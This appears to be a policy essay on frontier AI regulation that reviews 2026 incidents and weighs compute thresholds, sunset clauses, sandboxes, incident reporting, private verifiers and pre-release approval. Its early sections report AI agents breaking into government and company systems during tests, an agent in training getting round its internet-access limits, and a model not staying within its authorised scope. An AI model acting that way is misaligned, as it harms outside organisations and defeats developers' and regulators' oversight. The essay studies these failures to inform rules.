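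In Australia, a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, on 6 October. He apologised and said the company had waited to warn people because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but had learned that it was better to warn them while its information was still partial. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon agreed that the government might never have discovered the Medicare intrusion if OpenAI had not written to it.

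The Australian government set up a task force and is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would support. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) notes that the government also wants American AI companies to invest there, which may make it cautious about new rules.

### What the companies did without an order

The developers took more drastic steps than any regulator required. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. It published the cases on 30 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

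OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got round limits on its internet access. The Associated Press and other outlets reported that OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

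These measures cost far more than the state penalties. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search old records for misbehaving agents. Two days of that search cost as much as the maximum penalty for one SB 53 violation. By early October, the company had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents.

OpenAI also got faster at disclosing incidents. It took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion, but it reported a later incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. No new law came into force in between, but OpenAI was under pressure from bad publicity, worried customers and several governments, and outside researchers had revealed two incidents before the company did.

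Voluntary action also has limits. The September escape came only weeks after OpenAI had resumed training, and the company itself decides when a pause ends. On 4 September the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked developers to negotiate an agreement on the pace of development, with independent checks. They said the agreement should not replace legislation, but they expected the technology to move faster than governments could.

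### Washington's June order

The US government had already intervened much faster on 12 June, when it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were three days old. To comply, Anthropic cut off all its customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order as an export control directive that cited national security authorities, though some commentators treat it as action by executive order. Under American export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States, which would explain why the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

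Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate.

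If Anthropic's argument about marginal risk is right, the order probably prevented very little. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government may have had secret evidence. The suspension was at least easy to reverse, since Anthropic runs the models on servers it controls. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac, so customers were without a Fable model for less than 12 weeks.

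Speed is the best argument for such orders. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and announced the suspension the same day, whereas the Commission took weeks to send its first questions about a known attack. But if the reasons for an order are not published, other developers cannot learn from it what to fix, and outsiders cannot judge whether it was a false alarm.

It also targeted the wrong activity for that summer's incidents. Anthropic later disclosed that Mythos 5 was among the models that had broken into outside organisations during the company's own security tests, and cutting off customers would not have stopped those tests.

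### Do several rules catch what one misses?

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) looked for gaps in a much larger set of cases. It started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and kept those from 2020 to 2026. After scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other less relevant cases were removed, 480 incidents remained.

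They compared each incident with nine provisions from the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and a voluntary risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST. A program searched incident reports for keywords and combined the results with details such as who had discovered the problem. It then labelled each incident compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant or lacking evidence under each applicable provision.

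In 77.1% of incidents, the program found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires. It labelled 47 incidents, or 9.8%, non-compliant under two or more of the three frameworks. Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that several sets of rules do not provide a safety net by default.

The labels are weak evidence of compliance because they depend on what journalists and others happened to write, and a company may monitor its system carefully without any report mentioning it. Mumtaz and colleagues say they are not making legal judgments, but "non-compliant" is a misleading word for the AI Act results. The monitoring duties they used belong to the high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed until at least December 2027, so nobody could have broken those duties between 2020 and 2026. The NIST framework is voluntary, so a company cannot break it in the legal sense either.

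The GDPR was the only one of the three laws that companies had to obey throughout the period. It applied to 219 incidents, but the program could not classify 92.2% of them. The program labelled about nine non-compliant and eight compliant, far too few to show whether the law worked.

The 9.8% figure also does little to support the conclusion about safety nets. If 77.1% of the 480 incidents (370) failed under the AI Act, at most 47 of those also failed under another framework. The other 323 or more either met the other frameworks or could not be judged for lack of evidence. A supporter of plural rules could say that the frameworks cover different weaknesses, and Mumtaz and colleagues accept that this partly explains the low overlap. Their sample contains only failures, so it leaves out any harm that a second rule prevented after the first failed. A fair test would compare similar systems under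 one set of rules and under several.

Of the 24 incidents that a company's own monitoring had detected, 87.5% were at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the rest. This comparison is partly circular because the program used the way an incident came to light as part of its evidence of monitoring, so the two groups were bound to differ. Mumtaz and colleagues also warn that companies that monitor their systems may be better run in other ways, and that the database probably misses problems these companies fix quietly.

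The study covers systems already in use, while the intrusions into Hugging Face and Medicare happened during developers' own tests. The 2026 cases give a more direct reason to doubt that having several rules means one will catch what another misses. The EU Act has an exemption for testing, California's definition usually requires an injury, and Australia had no reporting duty, so all three could miss the same intrusion.

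### What can a few months show?

The Medicare case is enough on its own to show a gap in the main frontier AI laws. A developer can know for weeks that its agent broke into a government computer, and these laws do not clearly require it to tell anyone.

It takes much more data to learn whether a rule reduces the number of incidents. Suppose, with invented figures, that serious intrusions would average four a year without a rule and two with it. If the rule did nothing, about 24% of years would still have two or fewer intrusions by chance. A single quiet or bad year would therefore be weak evidence of whether the rule worked. The models also became much better at hacking during 2026, so incidents could have increased even if the rules made every developer more careful.

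Counts of known incidents also depend on how hard each company looks. Bonta's figure of 80 is so high partly because OpenAI spent a great deal of money searching its records. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases in them. That is somewhat reassuring, but a developer that never searched could also say that it had found none.

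## Which lessons from past rules can frontier AI rules use?

The incidents of 2026 exposed gaps in the first frontier AI laws, but they are too few to show which rules prevent harm. Legislators therefore also borrow from the regulation of older technologies. How much they can borrow depends on how closely AI resembles those technologies.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) recommends that governments reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. They think drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

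*AI as Normal Technology* separates what AI can do from what people do with it. Narayanan's slides of the same name describe four stages: researchers develop a method, companies build products with it, early users learn to use them, and organisations, laws and norms adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners, for instance, had to reorganise their factories to benefit from electricity. Narayanan cites a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. He expects AI's transformative effects to take decades.

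*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, so governments have many chances to intervene and can worry less about how fast models improve. It also argues that this would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system.

Slow adoption doesn't hold back attackers, who can cause harm without reorganising a company first, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on how well society prepares. For years, free programs that find software flaws far faster than people can have been available online. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because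 a system's owners can test it more thoroughly than outsiders can. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help for hospitals, schools and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

Critics reply that AI moves too fast for this. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about its limits no longer matter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. It also says that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, the tasks would become more than 20 times as long between June 2025, when New York's legislature passed its frontier AI bill, and January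 2027, when the law takes effect.

That trend mostly concerns software tasks, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Adoption has been slower. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). So capabilities can improve quickly while most businesses change slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

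They also predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. A donation isn't necessarily against the donor's interests, so this result casts doubt on the prediction but doesn't refute it.

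The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test. They could reply that a model with a route to the internet already counts as deployed. But rules about deployment would then have to cover developers' laboratories, which most such rules leave out. The attack also supports their emphasis on resilience, since Hugging Face itself detected it.

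In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) also rejects the label "normal technology". She points out that AI has an almost unlimited range of uses. That alone doesn't set AI apart from electricity, which is just as general and which governments regulate both directly and through rules on appliances. Her stronger point is that scientists don't understand why the models behave as they do. For instance, when researchers trained a model on insecure code, it also began advising users who were unhappy with their spouses to hire a hitman. An engineer can buy a car, take it apart and predict its behaviour from public science, but outsiders can't do this with a model that a company keeps secret.

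The last objection is that some AI harms cannot be undone. A steamboat explosion killed people on or near the boat, and regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft, but nobody can recall a model's published weights. Kapoor and Narayanan instead see this as a reason to doubt restrictions. They say freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions gain little time, and a government that wanted more time would need ever stricter control over what people may publish. That is a good argument against relying on restrictions alone. But a few months may be enough for software companies to fix the worst flaws in their products, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a short head start can help defenders.

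History is therefore a fairly good guide to how employers and hospitals will adopt AI and how governments neglect their own rules, but it is of little use for estimating how long a government has to act after the first warning.

### Compute thresholds

Like the American speed limit on supersonic flight, a compute threshold regulates something easier to measure than the danger itself. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that this worked well at first because developers improved their models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Regulators could follow the few companies with enough chips and roughly predict how capable the next model would be.

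California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a badly designed threshold. It covered a new model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations *and* cost more than $100 million. In 2024 the two tests covered much the same models, but the cost test would have excluded more of them as computing got cheaper. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites a projection that the price of 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. If the price fell by the same percentage each year, it would drop below $100 million in 2025. By 2029 a developer could use about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations before reaching the cost limit, without any change to the law.

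From 2027 a state agency could have changed the threshold for computing operations but not the one for cost, so it could have exempted more models but could not have extended the rules to models below the cost threshold.

*Radical Optionality*, an essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, says that the Chinese company DeepSeek made SB 1047's cost test more or less obsolete within months. DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind R1, its reasoning system. But that run took only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, 3% of the bill's computation threshold, so the bill would not have covered the model even without the cost test. The example is therefore better evidence against relying on computation at all than against the cost test.

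An early, more flexible version of SB 1047 also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations, but legislators removed this after technology companies objected. Winter and Bullock think the cost test was probably there to reassure start-ups. California's later law, SB 53, uses the company's revenue instead of the cost of training. A large developer can no longer avoid the rules by training cheaply, but a small company with a dangerous model is still exempt from most of the duties.

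Critics expect compute thresholds to cover too many models or too few. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, warn that ordinary models will soon pass a threshold meant for exceptional ones. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, reports that the computation used in training has grown more than fourfold each year. At that rate, a threshold set to match the largest model would, two years later, cover models trained with one-sixteenth of the computation then used for the largest. Caputo worries that thresholds will miss dangerous models, because "reasoning" systems gain ability by computing for longer when they answer. Both problems can occur at once, so a law could cover many harmless models while missing some dangerous ones.

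The EU leaves more room for judgment. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing such risk. Caputo doubts that this will help much if many companies build advanced models, because officials would be too busy to assess each one and would rely on the threshold instead.

A compute threshold is most useful for choosing which models to test first, with the developer's obligations then based on the results. Someone still has to update the threshold. Winter and Bullock would give that job to an agency, which can act faster than a legislature but is less accountable to voters.

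### Scheduled review and expiry dates

Legislators can also plan for their own mistakes. Dickinson and Frazier recommend a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it, and a mandatory review of whether the rule worked. They also suggest a sunrise clause, which delays a rule until, for example, the agency has enough experts to enforce it. Some researchers use the term "planned adaptive regulation" for rules that come with a schedule for gathering evidence and revising them.

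American air pollution limits are a good example of rules that changed after review. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review them every five years with advice from independent scientists. The EPA set a limit in 1987 for particles up to 10 micrometres across. In 1993 a study of six American cities linked smaller particles to higher death rates. The EPA had missed its deadline for a new review, so the American Lung Association sued, and a court ordered the agency to finish the review. In 1997 the EPA set its first limits for particles up to 2.5 micrometres across. It cut the allowed yearly average from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024.

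The EPA's five-year review deadline mattered because outsiders could enforce it in court, whereas nobody could force the FAA to revisit its supersonic ban by a fixed date. But the EPA also had air monitors and death records from many cities. There is no similar record of the dangers of AI models, and five years between reviews would be far too long for them. SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's main definitions every year from 2027, but the department can only recommend changes, so an outdated definition stays in force until the legislature acts.

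An expiry date can end a rule before anyone knows whether it works. In 1994 Congress banned some semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and it let the ban expire in 2004 while researchers still disagreed about its effects. Dickinson and Frazier like sunset clauses because supporters of a rule must present evidence to keep it. That requirement is reasonable for a rule about fraud, but it could end a good rule against catastrophes. Suppose a rule cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The chance of five years without a disaster is then about 95% with the rule and 90% without it, so such a period provides almost no evidence about whether the rule works.

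A sunrise clause delays a rule until the agency can enforce it. This can prevent the EU's recent problem, where a deadline approached before the technical standards were ready. But it also gives the rule's opponents a reason to keep the agency short of money. Setting a final date by which the rule must start would limit that tactic.

### Regulatory sandboxes

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a regulatory sandbox in 2016. A company could try a new financial product on a limited number of customers while officials watched, and the regulator could relax some of its rules for the trial. In a 2017 review, the authority reported that about 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first group went on to launch their product more widely.

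Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later compared firms that entered the sandbox with similar firms that had not. Entry increased the capital a firm raised by about 15%, and its chance of raising any by about 50%. These figures measure the benefit to companies and their investors, not whether the trials prevented harm to customers or whether the regulator wrote better rules afterwards.

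The results therefore have little bearing on catastrophic AI risk. A financial trial is safe mainly because it is small. If a payment app fails with 500 customers, the company can compensate them. Limiting an AI trial to 500 users offers much less protection if one of them could use the model to make a pathogen, or if the model could attack computers elsewhere. OpenAI's agents harmed outsiders in a test that had no customers.

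Sandboxes make more sense for AI that screens job applicants or helps doctors, where officials can see mistakes and the company can correct them. The EU's AI Act provides for this kind of trial. Companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith avoid fines under the Act but remain liable for any damage. For frontier models, the useful part of a sandbox is the supervision. Government testers could learn a lot by watching a developer's experiments, but the containment rules would need to be stricter than usual.

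### Disclosure and incident reporting

Disclosure rules can produce the evidence that later rules need. Hadfield proposes a national register of frontier models. Before deploying one in a country, a developer would tell the government in confidence how much computation and data it had used, what tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and dangers. The model wouldn't have to meet any standard. Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, which would give foreign developers a reason to register too.

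The government could also suspend a registration, which Hadfield says could work as an "off-switch". That makes her register stricter than it first appears, because the government could stop a model much as a licensing agency can. The off-switch would be hard to use on copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

A federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have been lighter. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months with their safety test results and details of how they protected their models. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on. Winter and Bullock also want stronger protection for whistleblowers, who can report what a company leaves out. SB 53's new protections for people who warn of catastrophic risks cover only employees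 whose job involves those risks.

Reports are useful only if somebody acts on them. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal arrived in a general inbox, and Australian officials took nine days to tell their own AI specialists. To address this problem, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a government coordinator who would sort incoming reports and send each to one of four expert groups. The groups would cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each would have a response ready in advance, such as cutting a system off from the network. Mehta also wants the reporting form reviewed at least once a year, and a faster way to revise it when new kinds of risk appear.

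Mehta also proposes a score for how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

ECAR stands for effective compute-at-risk. *C* is the model's effective training computation, *A* is its autonomy, and *R* is its reach, meaning the share of users and systems it could affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1. Models with high scores would need more testing and tighter controls. The weak point is *R*, because a model scores close to zero if its developer believes it is isolated. If the developer puts *R* at 0.01 and the true figure is 0.5, the score is 50 times too low. OpenAI made this kind of mistake in July, when it wrongly believed it had isolated its agents. Mehta suggests a minimum *R* for very capable models, but it is small.

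Disclosure can also become a formality. Dickinson and Frazier point to the environmental reports that American agencies must write before large projects, which can cost $250,000 to $2 million each. Little is known about their overall costs and benefits. An AI agency without experts could likewise collect safety plans for years as an empty routine. That risk is a reason to hire experts before adding more forms, but the agency should still ask for reports because it needs information to learn from.

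### Licensed private verifiers

Governments could instead let private companies do much of the regulating. In 2023 Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets. The government would set a target, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to meet it. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would audit them and could withdraw their licences. The appeal is that private firms can offer higher salaries than the civil service and change their methods without waiting for a new law.

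Two California bills from 2025 include parts of this idea. SB 813, as introduced, would have the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and would give developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state, which would publish information about them and accept reports of misconduct.

The main danger is that verifiers will compete by being lenient. Protection from lawsuits makes a certificate valuable to a developer even if the certificate is wrong, so a strict verifier may lose customers. The rating agencies that approved subprime mortgage securities had a similar incentive, because the companies selling the securities paid them. A public list of auditors, as in AB 1405, would help expose outright fraud, but it wouldn't stop developers from choosing the most lenient auditor on it.

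In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to change how some factories were audited. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

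Legislators could easily copy the first two changes for AI. Illinois, for example, lets each developer choose and pay its own auditor, but the state could assign one instead. Repeating the measurements is harder, because a model's danger has no true reading to check against, as chimney smoke does. A lenient verifier could also look as good as a strict one for many years if no disaster happens. The government would therefore need its own testers to check the verifiers' work, so private verification reduces the need for public expertise less than it seems to.

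### Approval before release

Approval regulation requires a developer to get the regulator's permission before going ahead. *Certified Safe* bases its version on how the FAA certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission to begin training a very large model, and would have to describe its security measures and estimate the model's capabilities. During training, the regulator would list specific safety requirements, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. If the experiments succeeded, the regulator would set conditions for release and later monitoring.

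*Certified Safe*, published in 2024, supports the FAA's approach by reporting that American commercial aviation had had only two deaths since 2010, with over ten million flights a year. That record is impressive, but it leaves out crashes abroad. The FAA also certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that the agency had relied heavily on Boeing's own assessments. An AI regulator would depend even more on developers.

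Aircraft engineers also know what to test. They can calculate the load on a wing and bend the wing until it breaks. *Certified Safe* says that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements for a safe AI model, or reliable experiments to check them. It also says that a developer might use an unapproved model internally. Requiring permission before training would at least bring the regulator into the laboratory before anything like the July attack, unlike a rule that applied only to products for sale.

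Requiring approval is a bet that the dangers are serious and close, and that tests can find them. If the dangers turn out to be small, the public waits longer for useful products, and companies that already have approval gain protection from new competitors, which would give them a reason to defend the system. A six-month review would also be long for this industry, because at the pace Anthropic reports, the length of task that models can complete would nearly triple in that time. If the dangers are real but the tests miss them, the regulator approves a dangerous model and gives its users false confidence.

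### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock want governments to start building their ability to regulate now, but to hold back heavy rules until the need is clear. They think that within ten years AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, that nobody can predict how, and that a capable agency takes years to build. They therefore want governments to begin collecting reports, hiring experts and testing models at once, and to be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount of money on this work.

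Winter and Bullock oppose strict rules now because governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home recording of music, and personal computers soon made it mostly obsolete. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would lower the overall risk, since authoritarian countries would carry on with the research.

They would accept a 95% chance of wasting money on a policy if the other 5% might improve the most important invention in history. This resembles an argument they resist elsewhere, where they think the tiny chance of an infinite loss is little help in deciding whether to restrict AI, because its benefits might be infinite too. The cases differ because wasted spending has a limit and the loss from a catastrophe may not. That is a fair reason to spend generously, but it doesn't help a government choose between programmes.

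The strategy depends on officials recognising a serious danger in time and still being able to act. In the option-value model, a planner keeps options open by holding the technology back. Radical optionality instead keeps the government's legal options open while companies go ahead, and some of those options may disappear in the meantime. For example, even a government with excellent experts and emergency powers couldn't recall a dangerous model once a company had published its weights.

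Politicians may also adopt only part of the strategy, keeping rules light without building the expertise that was supposed to make them safe. A legislature can avoid heavy rules by doing nothing, but building a well-paid agency takes money and years of attention. Kapoor and Narayanan, who want many of the same preparations, admit that the American government is not good at this kind of ordinary policymaking.

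| | Approval before release | Radical optionality |
|---|---|---|
| Danger is close and tests can find it | The regulator stops the model | Officials must notice and act in time |
| Danger is close but tests miss it | The regulator approves the model | Officials may learn of the danger only from an incident |
| Danger is distant or small | Useful products arrive late, and established companies gain protection | The government wastes money on capacity it doesn't need |

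Radical optionality does less harm than requiring approval if the danger is small. Requiring approval is better if the danger is close and tests work, especially for irreversible harms. *Radical Optionality* mentions if-then commitments, which could combine the two. A legislature could pass an approval law now that takes effect only when a model shows a particular ability, such as giving an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon. Officials would not have to start drafting the law in an emergency, and developers of weaker models would face no delay.

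Choosing the trigger is difficult. A trigger based on the developer's own test results gives the developer a reason to test less thoroughly, while one based on an incident takes effect only after someone has been harmed. A government tester with its own access to unreleased models would be harder to avoid, but Britain's tester, for example, still depends on developers to provide that access.
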